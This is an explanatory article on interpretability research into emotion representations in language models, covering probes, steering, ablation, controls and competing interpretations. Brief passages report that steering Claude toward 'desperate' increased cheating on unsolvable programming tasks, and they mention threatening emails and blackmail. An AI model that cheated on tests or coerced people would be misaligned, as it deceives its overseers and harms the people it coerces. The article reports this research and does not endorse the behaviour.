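# How language models represent emotions, intentions and social cues, and whether these representations steer their behaviour

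## How researchers look for emotions and intentions inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Between taking in a message and producing a reply, it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal states. Researchers in a field called interpretability have developed ways to read these states and to alter them while the model runs. Some of them study how models represent the emotion a passage conveys, what a person in it believes or intends, and what sort of user is writing. People turn to chatbots when they are grieving, lonely or panicking, and a developer who could read or adjust the relevant states might stop a bad reply before the user sees it. Most of these researchers set aside the separate question of whether a model feels anything.

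In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) wrote a test message meant to evoke desperation without naming it. The writer of the message has been out of work for 18 months, has no savings left, has just received an eviction notice and no longer knows what to do. The researchers gave the message to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, the AI company where they work. Just before the model's reply, they found a raised level of an internal pattern that they had labelled "desperate".

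That finding bears on three questions, which are easy to run together:

- **Encoding.** Do the internal states carry information about the distress, over and above the fact that words like "eviction" occur?
- **Attribution.** Does the model tie the distress to the user, and not to the landlord, to people in general or to the tone of the reply it is about to write?
- **Use.** Would the reply come out differently if this information were missing?

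A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. A model might register desperation as a property of the topic without attributing it to anyone. It might attribute it to the right person and still produce the same list of housing agencies that it would give a student writing an essay on evictions. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) opens with this last possibility, that a model may encode information about an emotion without using it for the judgement at hand.

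### Tokens, layers and training

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (several thousand in the mid-sized models discussed below), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bat" can lose its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. A feed-forward block (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately.

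The list of numbers for one token at one layer is an *activation*. Layers do not overwrite it. They add to it, and the running sum is the *residual stream*. In the notation of a large survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with small technical steps left out, the residual stream $h$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

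where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has made its contribution. Because every layer reads from this shared sum and writes to it, researchers can read or change it at any depth. They do have to choose a place. An activation at the word "eviction" in an early layer may reflect little beyond that word, while one at the end of the message can draw on everything before it. A favourite spot in chat models is the Assistant colon, the ":" after the word "Assistant", which is the last token before the reply starts.

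Training happens in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of mostly human writing, which produces a base model. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that some grasp of emotion helps with this task, since a frustrated customer and a satisfied one write different next sentences. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of instructions followed well, and then on human ratings of its answers. A model could therefore learn a representation of desperation from novels and forums and later use it when replying as a chatbot, which is one reason to compare base models with post-trained ones.

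### Emotion, intention and social cue

In practice, researchers in this area treat an emotion as a label on text. Khan and colleagues used 7,417 passages from GoEmotions, a public dataset, each with one of eight labels: joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear or disgust. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write stories in which a character experiences one of 171 named emotions, so their labels belong to a character rather than a passage. The two procedures therefore capture slightly different things, and neither measures experience.

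Psychologists often place emotions on two scales, and the studies use both. *Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, with joy and contentment at one end and fear and sadness at the other. *Arousal* is how intense or activated it is. Enthusiasm and outrage are both high in arousal although their valence is opposite, while nostalgia and fulfilment are low in arousal. A method that picks up only valence could tell the eviction message from a wedding announcement but not from a complaint about a late parcel.

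An intention is what a person aims to do or bring about. Studies usually examine intentions through *theory of mind*, which Keller and Eisenmann define as the ability to track the mental states of others, including their beliefs. In the eviction message, the writer's intention is unclear, because the last line could be a request for practical advice or a sign that the writer is thinking of self-harm. The right reply depends on which it is.

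A social cue is anything in a message that lets a reader infer who the writer is or how they relate to the person they are addressing. Examples include spelling that suggests a child, technical vocabulary and open attempts to win approval. Here the cues suggest an adult who rents, has been short of money for a long time and mentions nobody who could help.

### Reading a state: probes and class means

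Most of the tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a concept corresponds to a *direction* in the space of activations, and that the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts work like this, and substantial evidence against a strong version, in which all of them do. Even a direction that works well may be only one of several places where a model represents the concept.

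A *linear probe* is the simplest tool for reading a property from a model's activations. Researchers run texts with known labels, such as desperate and calm, through the model, record the activations and fit a weighted sum of them that separates the two groups. If the sum also sorts new texts correctly, the property is *decodable*. This is limited evidence that the model encodes the property. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) defines decodable information as information that can be read at a site in the network, whether or not the model itself uses it there. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add that however accurate the probe is, some other concept computed earlier in the network may shape both the activation it reads and the behaviour researchers want to explain.

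The *difference of class means* does without a fitted classifier. Researchers average the activations for each group and subtract:

$$v = \mu_{\text{desperate}} - \mu_{\text{calm}}.$$

With many emotions, the usual practice is to subtract an average over emotions in place of a single opposite. Khan and colleagues subtract the mean of the other seven; Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the mean across their whole set. To score a new activation $h$, they project it onto the direction:

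$$s = \frac{h^\top v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and that calm texts averaged $(1, 2)$ and desperate texts averaged $(5, 2)$. Then $v = (4, 0)$, and the average score is 1 for calm texts and 5 for desperate texts. If the eviction message produces the activation $(4, 3)$, its score is 4, close to the desperate average. The second number does not affect the score because its average is the same in both groups.

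A fitted probe and a difference of means can point in noticeably different directions even when the labels and texts are the same. Suppose desperate messages tend to be longer, and message length also varies a great deal within each group. The difference of means includes the length component. A good classifier discounts it, because it is a noisy guide. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the whole range between the two with the formula

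$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} v,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ records how widely activations spread within each class and $I$ is the identity matrix. A very large $\lambda$ gives back the difference of means; a small one gives a direction corrected for noise. In three open models, for the concepts of truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed the model's behaviour. Changing behaviour worked better nearer the difference of means, and the pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. So when a good probe makes a poor lever, the concept may still matter to the model, and the researcher may have pushed in the wrong direction.

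### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and class means find what researchers already have labels for. A *sparse autoencoder* works without labels. It is a small second network that rewrites each activation $x$ as a long list of candidate features, most of them zero at any moment, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. *LangFIR* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

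ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training rewards a faithful copy $\hat{x}$. The classic version also penalizes the total size of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Each feature has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, so researchers can turn it up or down separately. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) does this to control emotion. People or other models name the features afterwards from the texts that activate them most.

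*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders found an average of 251 emotion features per model, about 3.3 per layer for each emotion. These features emerge in the middle and later layers and account for a substantial part of the causal effect on the emotion label that the model predicts. The evidence for this effect comes from estimating how the features change the output, and the autoencoder alone would not have provided it. Joshi and colleagues point out that training yields one sparse description of the activations among possibly many, and that a label such as "despair" shows only that someone can predict when the feature will be active. Automated scoring of such labels can even give high marks to features of random structure.

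### Changing a state: steering and ablation

None of this reaches the question of use. For that, researchers intervene. *Steering* adds a scaled direction to the activation while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses its direction. Since activations differ greatly in size between models and layers, researchers tend to state strength relative to the activation's length. Khan and colleagues used pushes of 1, 2.5 and 5 percent of that length. In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strength of 0.1 means a push one tenth as long as the average activation at that layer.

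*Ablation* takes out whatever component of the activation lies along the direction, and leaves the rest:

$$h' = h - \frac{h^\top v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

In the invented example, steering the eviction message with $\alpha = 0.5$ moves it from $(4, 3)$ to $(6, 3)$, while ablation moves it to $(0, 3)$. Ablating a vector differs from subtracting it. Steering with $\alpha = -0.5$ lowers every activation by the same amount, so a calm text that scored 1 drops to −1, whereas ablation brings every score to 0. Later layers can restore a direction that was removed at an earlier one, so the thorough version of ablation removes it after every layer and at every token, as Jisun did in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (2026), a study of empathy.

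Adding a direction tests whether it is *sufficient* to produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is *necessary*. If researchers add the "desperate" direction in a conversation where nobody is desperate, change nothing else, and the replies turn frantic, then raising that component was sufficient in that setting. This does not show that frantic replies normally arise this way, since the model may have other routes to them. If researchers remove the direction when the model answers the eviction message, and the reply loses its urgency, then the component was necessary for that urgency. But the definitions in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* make clear that damage from a removal does not identify what information the removed part carried or why the model needed it.

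According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a direction is necessary only for the range of inputs tried, and steering suggests that it is sufficient only in the context tried. Failed tests are harder to interpret than successful ones. Barez and colleagues note that transformers can store and process the same information in many places, so a model may behave the same after losing one direction and still rely on the concept. Steering may fail because the push was too weak, the layer was wrong or, as Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest, the direction was chosen for detection.

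Both operations can also put the model into states that no real text would produce. In the two-number example, ablation left the eviction message with a score of 0, lower than the calm average of 1, so it did not make the message neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is also an arbitrary value when researchers switch off whole components of a model, and that they often substitute the component's average or its value on a different input. In a steering experiment in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know the conditions agreed that a push along a line from joy to anger shifted the tone as intended. The text stayed fluent when pushed towards joy but became garbled profanity when pushed towards anger. This is some causal evidence that the line affects tone, but it reveals little about how the model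 writes a coherent angry reply.

### Controls

Every result of this sort needs something to compare it with, and three checks recur.

When each activation contains thousands of numbers and there are only a few hundred examples, a classifier can separate almost any two groups it was fitted on. Researchers therefore check whether a direction also works on *held-out data*, texts not used to find it. A stricter test uses texts from a different source. Khan and colleagues, for example, chose which layer to study by how well their emotion directions worked on both unseen GoEmotions examples and a separate collection of empathetic dialogues.

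*Random directions of equal size* serve as a control for steering and ablation. Any large enough disturbance changes what a model writes, so a change after either intervention proves little unless a random disturbance of the same size has less effect. Khan and colleagues ran this comparison on two small open models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. From the eight emotion scores alone, a probe sorted tweets into positive and negative with 88.66 percent accuracy in the smaller model and 90.70 percent in the larger, so the emotion directions clearly carry information about sentiment. The researchers then removed part of the emotion component from the activations while the models sorted the tweets themselves, and compared the effect with that of 50 random removals of matched size. Removing the emotion component lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than the random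 removals did in the smaller model, and by 1.10 points more in the larger. On sentences from film reviews the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A probe can therefore read sentiment accurately from directions whose partial removal harms the model's own sorting only slightly more than a random removal does. Because the matching kept the removals small, these figures do not measure how much the models depend on emotion information in total.

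Researchers have defined equal size in two ways. Khan and colleagues changed the activations by the same amount for each direction. Sadeghi and Becker matched the side effect, measured as the average shift in the model's next-token predictions after neutral sentences, so that no direction could seem more effective just because it disturbed the model more. Activation changes of the same size can have quite different side effects, so a comparison that holds under one definition may not hold under the other.

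*Checks for surface wording* help establish whether a model encodes the concept a probe is meant to detect. A desperation probe might respond only to words like "eviction" and "savings". Sofroniew and colleagues held the wording almost constant and changed the meaning by altering only the dose in a sentence about taking a painkiller. Jisun estimated how much of a probe's score a separate measure of the text's surface could predict, subtracted that part, and tested whether the rest still told the groups apart. Jisun corrected only the probe's readings, however. The vector used for steering was still the plain difference of means, including any influence of surface wording.

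## Three views of what these representations do

Even if all the controls confirm that the "desperate" pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises before the reply to the eviction message, researchers can still disagree about what that means. Sofroniew and colleagues treat the pattern as part of what determines how the assistant behaves. Researchers in an older, sceptical line of work on probes would treat it as information that can be extracted from the model, and would ask for separate proof that the model relies on it. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, accept that the pattern carries information and influences the reply, but deny that this amounts to an emotion, even a "functional" one.

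### The assistant as a character

The Anthropic argument starts from the premise that some grasp of emotion helps a model predict human writing. The model benefits from learning how an emotion connects the situation that provokes it to the behaviour that follows, since a character consumed by guilt makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. Sofroniew and colleagues expect the same to hold for hunger, fatigue and disorientation. They chose to study emotions because chatbots express concern or enthusiasm all the time but rarely claim to have bodies.

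Post-training then has the model write the part of one particular character, an AI assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a novelist, and in a summary for general readers they compare it to a method actor, whose beliefs about what the character feels affect the performance. Developers want this character to be helpful, honest and harmless, but they cannot specify its conduct in every situation. In situations they haven't specified, the model relies on what it learned about people. So if desperate people in the training text take reckless shortcuts, the assistant may do the same in a similar situation, even if nobody intended it.

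Sofroniew and colleagues contrast this account with shallow pattern-matching, and it makes three further predictions. The model should use the same directions for the user, a fictional character and the assistant, because it treats all three as characters. These directions should already exist in the base model. Altering them should change what the assistant does, even in tasks with no emotional vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues report evidence for each prediction. For example, steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. They call the resulting patterns of expression and behaviour "functional emotions", without claiming that the model feels anything.

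One objection is that the model is only simulating a character. It works out how a desperate person would act, but the assistant is no more desperate than an actor playing that person. Sofroniew and colleagues accept most of the premise, agreeing that the representations belong to general machinery for modelling characters and probably come from pretraining. But a language model does all its work as an assistant in character. If the character decides to send a threatening email and has access to an email account, a real person receives the email. Whatever the model uses to simulate the character therefore helps determine what the system does.

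That is good evidence that the representations matter for behaviour. It does not show that they are emotions in the human sense, and Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that it does. They point out that the model has no body and no evolved emotional circuitry, and that a human feels emotions from one first-person perspective, while these representations apply equally to anyone in the text. They also expect many other representations to contribute to behaviours such as blackmail.

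They do conclude that researchers should be willing to use the vocabulary of human psychology. They concede that attributing human emotions to a chatbot can lead to misplaced trust or over-attachment, but argue that someone who refuses to think in those terms may miss the model's behaviour. When they call a model "desperate", they mean that it has a measurable pattern with measurable effects. This argument depends on the label being right, which the work on probes calls into question.

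### Readable without being used

Much of the sceptical case comes from experiments on ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018. The logic of these experiments still applies to current chatbots, but the exact numbers do not, because ELMo and BERT are far smaller.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe tells researchers about the model or only about the probe. If an activation preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently flexible classifier with enough examples can learn any task from it. To measure this, they gave their probes a nonsense task to learn. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "run" might always count as a preposition. No rule of grammar helps here, and the probe has to memorize the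 words one by one. They defined the *selectivity* of a probe as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On the first layer of ELMo, a small neural network used as a probe tagged 97.3 percent of words correctly and scored 92.8 percent on the nonsense task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The two probes are equally good if judged by accuracy on the real task. Accuracy can also mislead about where a model represents something. The first layer did slightly better than the second on real tags (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the second was clearly more selective.

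Other researchers have questioned the measure. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74.48 percent on a control task of this kind, which made it look unselective, but a different test of the same probe suggested the opposite. Activations carry the identity of the word, which determines its random tag, so the representation can help a probe predict random labels, contrary to what the measure assumes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the amount of information needed to transmit the probe together with the labels, which penalizes a probe for memorizing. Researchers still use control tasks. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at the baseline, while probes trained on the real labels scored between 94 and 100 percent.

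Emotion vectors are differences between class means rather than fitted probes, so memorization is probably a smaller worry for them than confounds such as message length.

A probe may also detect information that is present in the model but that the model doesn't use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing for this by removing the information. They fitted a linear classifier for a property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated the process on what remained until no classifier did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered representations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures below are percentages.

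| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction, intact | After removing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.53 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.00 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify quite well where phrases begin, but removing that information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing a property harmed word prediction. They concluded that high probe accuracy for a property does not entail that later parts of the network use it.

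The table also gives a reason for caution about the method, because erasing grammatical dependency meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 at random did nearly as much damage. In these runs, BERT could also see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.82 points, against 0.25 for random removal. The effect is small, but it suggests that BERT may use information for one task that it doesn't use for another. Elazar and colleagues add that the procedure erases only what a linear classifier can find, and that it may also remove properties correlated with the target.

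*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) breaks the test into four parts. For the eviction message, the test would require that desperation is decodable, that removing it makes the reply worse, that a random removal worsens the reply less, and that restoring the information makes the reply recover. Steering with an emotion vector tests sufficiency, so it cannot replace the removal steps.

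It is also unclear what to call a direction. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons, a common way to work out what a neuron represents. On questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences starting with a date. On novels, the top sentences described characters pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

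Random directions produced the same illusion. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80 percent of the top-ten lists for neurons and 82 percent of those for random directions, but in only 14 percent of randomly drawn sets of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to geometry. Each collection of text occupies its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble one another. How they resemble one another will differ between collections.

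Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish *global* concepts, for which a direction keeps its meaning in all kinds of text, from *dataset-level* concepts, for which it has that meaning in only one kind. An emotion vector computed from short stories might represent desperation in general or only the way desperate characters behave in those stories. Testing the vector on other kinds of text can help distinguish these possibilities. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions along which the frequency of a word changed steadily in more than one collection of text.

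Jisun combines these arguments in the 2026 study of empathy, citing Hewitt and Liang for the gap between probe accuracy and encoding, Elazar and colleagues for the gap between encoding and use, and Bolukbasi and colleagues for directions that lose their apparent meaning under control. Applying the arguments to a chatbot adds a difficulty, because someone or something has to judge the empathy of a reply, whereas BERT's word predictions can be checked against a right answer. Jisun therefore separates three questions: whether a probe can read empathy from the activations, whether pushing the activations along the direction changes an automated empathy score, and whether people notice any difference.

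The study also counts a flat score after steering as evidence of no effect only if the scoring method can detect a change of the expected size, and Jisun checks this before interpreting the result. This check guards against overconfident scepticism as much as against overconfident claims from probing. In the experiments, steering along easily readable directions gave at most partial control over the automated scores.

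### What an emotion would have to do

Goldenberg and Gross, who approach the question from the psychology of human emotion, object to the word "functional" but do not dispute the experiments on Claude. They think Sofroniew and colleagues reduce the function of an emotion to recognizing a kind of situation and shaping the output. They argue that emotions serve at least two functions in humans.

One function of emotions is to interpret situations, through a process psychologists call *appraisal*. A person registers whether an event is new, whether it matters to them, whether they can control it and who caused it. Because people judge these things differently, the same event can frighten one person, excite another and leave a third indifferent. Goldenberg and Gross see a real similarity in Claude, which also seems to evaluate the context of a conversation and represent its emotional significance.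 They describe the evidence on this function as partial support in their abstract and as mixed in their conclusion.

Goldenberg and Gross are troubled that Sofroniew and colleagues found one consistent vector per emotion. A meta-analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies by Lindquist and colleagues found no consistent or specific link between emotion categories and distinct brain regions. Later work by Satpute and colleagues found that the pattern for a given emotion varies between people and between occasions. On this view, the brain constructs fear anew each time, so a constant "afraid" vector looks to them more like knowledge of what fear means than fear itself.

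This is the weaker half of their case. The Anthropic researchers drew up the list of 171 emotion words in advance, so the division into 171 emotions is little evidence of whether the model itself keeps emotions separate. Each vector is also an average over about 1,200 stories. Averaging discards the differences between stories, so the vectors don't show how much the model's representation of fear varies from one text to the next. Nor is a direction spread over thousands of numbers the counterpart of a brain region. The two camps are closer than they look, because Sofroniew and colleagues liken what the model learned to the theory of constructed emotion. That theory's best-known advocate, Lisa Feldman Barrett, is one of the authorities Goldenberg and Gross cite against them.

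The other function of an emotion is to reorganize how a person responds. Fear narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions about it, makes emotional material easier to remember and prepares the body to flee. Anger pushes people towards confrontation, and guilt towards making amends. These shifts last longer than a reflex but not as long as a mood, and Goldenberg and Gross regard them as part of the emotion rather than its consequences. They find nothing comparable in Claude. The model performs the same fixed sequence of computations for every token, and an emotion representation influences the next word as any other feature of the context does.

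Models do run through a fixed sequence, but this doesn't rule out reorganization. Each layer's attention step takes the residual stream as input, so a stronger "afraid" component could change which earlier tokens the later layers draw on. A model that reasons in text before acting can also take more or fewer steps to reach a decision. Experiments are needed to find out whether emotion vectors have these effects. The Anthropic experiments mostly measured what the model wrote and chose, so they give Goldenberg and Gross little evidence of reorganization, but they don't show that it is absent.

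Goldenberg and Gross would change their minds and be ready to say that a language model has emotions if there were evidence that its emotion representations cause interpretable changes in attention, processing speed, and the type and likelihood of responses. These changes would have to be sustained and involve several systems at once, so a shift in the probability of the next token would not be enough. They do not require a body, a face or conscious feeling. Their example is a group of people under a common threat, whose collective attention narrows and whose decisions speed up although no single body contains the group's fear.

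To test this, researchers could follow the eviction message with a long lease pasted in by the user. They would check whether the model gives more weight to deadlines and penalties than it otherwise would, whether this lasts for several turns, and whether it subsides once the landlord withdraws the notice. They would then have to show that the "desperate" component caused the change, rather than the plain information that the user faces eviction.

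Sofroniew and colleagues had already replied to one part of this standard, the requirement that an emotion last. They concede that their vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. But while a brain has to sustain a state through continuous activity, a transformer can use attention to retrieve earlier activations when they become relevant. The activations computed at "eviction notice" remain available for the rest of the conversation, so an assistant might respond consistently to the user's distress across twenty turns without holding any "distress" pattern in between. On this view, continuous presence may be the wrong requirement for such a system.

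The reply is persuasive about persistence but does not address reorganization. A forgetful person who rereads a note saying "you are in danger" before every decision could behave consistently for hours. Whether that resembles fear depends on how each reading affects the decision, which cannot be inferred from the person's ability to retrieve the note. Goldenberg and Gross wrote two months later and do not discuss the reply.

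### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about the word "emotion", and no experiment will resolve it. Four other points are open to testing.

One question is whether a direction tracks meaning or wording. For the character account to hold, the "desperate" vector must respond to the predicament in the eviction message even when the user describes it in flat, cheerful or unusual language. If the vector instead responds to certain words or a certain genre, Bolukbasi and colleagues' illusion is the better explanation, and the vector doesn't support the argument about appraisal.

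The views also differ on whose emotion the model represents. Sofroniew and colleagues expect the model to use the same machinery for all characters, so a high "desperate" reading does not by itself identify who is desperate. Goldenberg and Gross consider it crucial to know whose emotion it is, because representing another person's fear is not the same as being afraid. Someone building a crisis monitor also needs to know, because a distressed user and an assistant about to write a panicky reply call for different responses.

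The views disagree less than their rhetoric suggests about whether a model uses the signals that researchers can read from it. Sofroniew and colleagues base their case on interventions on the model as well as probes. It is still disputed how much a successful intervention proves about ordinary behaviour, and whether a result for one emotion in one model extends to others. A model might use its representation of "desperate" when it decides whether to cheat on a programming task, but make little use of an equally readable empathy direction when it comforts someone.

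Finally, it is unclear whether results from laboratory prompts hold in real conversations. Even the case studies that Sofroniew and colleagues describe as naturalistic come from transcripts of model evaluations, not conversations with the public, and Jisun tested single replies to single prompts. A person in crisis over an eviction may write for hours, change the subject, make a joke and then return to the eviction. Recall by attention would have to work across the whole conversation, as would any lasting reorganization of the kind that Goldenberg and Gross require.

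## How emotion vectors are extracted and checked in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The texts used to extract the "desperate" vector partly determine whether it responds to desperate situations or just to particular words. Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 emotion words, including near-synonyms (afraid, frightened, scared, terrified) and a few words that many people would not call emotions, such as "sleepy", "stubborn" and "vigilant". They combined each word with 100 topics, such as an artist who discovers that someone has tattooed their work, two coworkers stuck in a lift for three hours, and a tenant who receives an eviction notice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories of about a paragraph each for every combination, for a total of 205,200 stories.

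The prompt required the model to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting, without ever using the emotion word or a direct synonym. In one of the "desperate" stories, a man whose rent cheque has bounced takes his games console and headphones to a pawn shop, chewing the inside of his cheek until he tastes blood. If the stories had used the word "desperate", the resulting vector might have detected little more than the word itself.

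The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that they conveyed the intended emotion, but did not publish a pass rate. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had the same Claude model write 205,200 new stories from the same prompt, which forbids naming the emotion, and coded 300 of them. Of these, 298 clearly depicted the right emotion and none named it, though Hollowell was the only coder. Weaker models break the ban more often. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, analysed a smaller corpus for which Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, wrote 1,300 texts from the Anthropic prompt. The corpus's compiler discarded 493 of them, almost all for naming the emotion.

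### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues ran each story through Claude and recorded the residual stream at every layer. Within a story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over the 1,200 stories for each emotion $e$, which gives a mean $\mu_e$, and subtracted the mean across all emotions:

$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \mu_{e'}.$$

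The subtraction removes whatever the stories share regardless of emotion. Claude wrote about the eviction notice as often for "amused" and "grateful" as for "desperate", so the topic contributes equally to every mean. A man called Marcus appears in the published samples for "desperate", "nervous", "surprised", "calm" and "loving", so his effect on the means should largely cancel too.

The vectors still responded at times to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers generated a set of emotionless dialogues in which a person asks an AI for help with code, facts or practical tasks. The prompt for these dialogues even ruled out pleasantries like "Great question!". The activations on neutral text vary for reasons that presumably have nothing to do with emotion. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which they vary most, ranked by how much of the variation each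 one accounts for. The researchers kept as many of these directions, $u_1, u_2, \ldots$, as it took to explain 50 percent of the variance, and projected them out of every emotion vector:

$$v'_e = v_e - \sum_k (v_e^\top u_k)\,u_k.$$

An invented example with three emotions and three numbers per activation shows why this can matter. Suppose the mean activations are

$$\mu_{\text{afraid}} = (3,1,2), \quad \mu_{\text{calm}} = (-1,1,4), \quad \mu_{\text{happy}} = (1,4,3).$$

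The mean of the three is $(1,2,3)$. Subtracting it gives

$$v_{\text{afraid}} = (2,-1,-1), \quad v_{\text{calm}} = (-2,-1,1), \quad v_{\text{happy}} = (0,2,0).$$

A new message produces the activation $(2.5, 1.5, 7)$. Subtracting the same mean leaves the centred activation $x = (1.5, -0.5, 4)$. Its score on each vector is the projection $x^\top v / \lVert v \rVert$ from the first section. For calm, the numerator is $1.5 \times (-2) + (-0.5) \times (-1) + 4 \times 1 = 1.5$ and the vector's length is $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$, so the score is 0.61. For afraid, the numerator is $3 + 0.5 - 4 = -0.5$, so the score is −0.20. Happy scores $-1/2 = -0.50$, so calm has the highest score and the message looks calm.

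The new message looks calm because its third number is 4. Suppose this axis reflects formality. The new message is very formal, and the calm vector includes some formality because the calm stories happened to be a little more formal than the others. The procedure uses the neutral dialogues to find what to remove. If their activations have a variance of 1 along each of the first two axes and 6 along the third, the third axis accounts for 6/8, or 75 percent, of the total. That exceeds 50 percent, so the procedure removes only one component, $u_1 = (0,0,1)$. For afraid, $v^\top u_1 = -1$, so the cleaned vector is $(2,-1,-1) + (0,0,1) = (2,-1,0)$. The same operation turns calm into $(-2,-1,0)$ and leaves happy unchanged.

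| Emotion | Vector before | Score before | Vector after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid | (2, −1, −1) | −0.5/√6 = −0.20 | (2, −1, 0) | 3.5/√5 = 1.57 |
| Calm | (−2, −1, 1) | 1.5/√6 = 0.61 | (−2, −1, 0) | −2.5/√5 = −1.12 |
| Happy | (0, 2, 0) | −1/2 = −0.50 | (0, 2, 0) | −1/2 = −0.50 |

With the confound gone, the message scores highest on afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues found a milder effect in practice. The projection smoothed out some fluctuation from token to token, but their qualitative findings also held without it. In Hollowell's version, on Google's open base model Gemma 2 27B, the projection removed 18 percent of the variance of the emotion vectors. It could also remove some emotional information, since a direction that varies in neutral text might carry some.

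The procedure produces one vector per emotion at each layer. For most analyses, Sofroniew and colleagues used a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, but they do not say which layer or how many Claude has. Others who have followed the procedure have had to convert that fraction to a specific layer in their own models. Hollowell used layer 31 of 46, and *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony with 23 emotions, used layer 21 of 32 in a Llama model.

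### Do the vectors find the right emotion?

The researchers first looked at where in the stories the vectors were active. Activation was generally strongest in the parts where a character shows an emotion or the reader can infer one. They then ran the vectors over large public collections of documents and conversations, and confirmed that the passages with the strongest activation illustrated the corresponding emotion.

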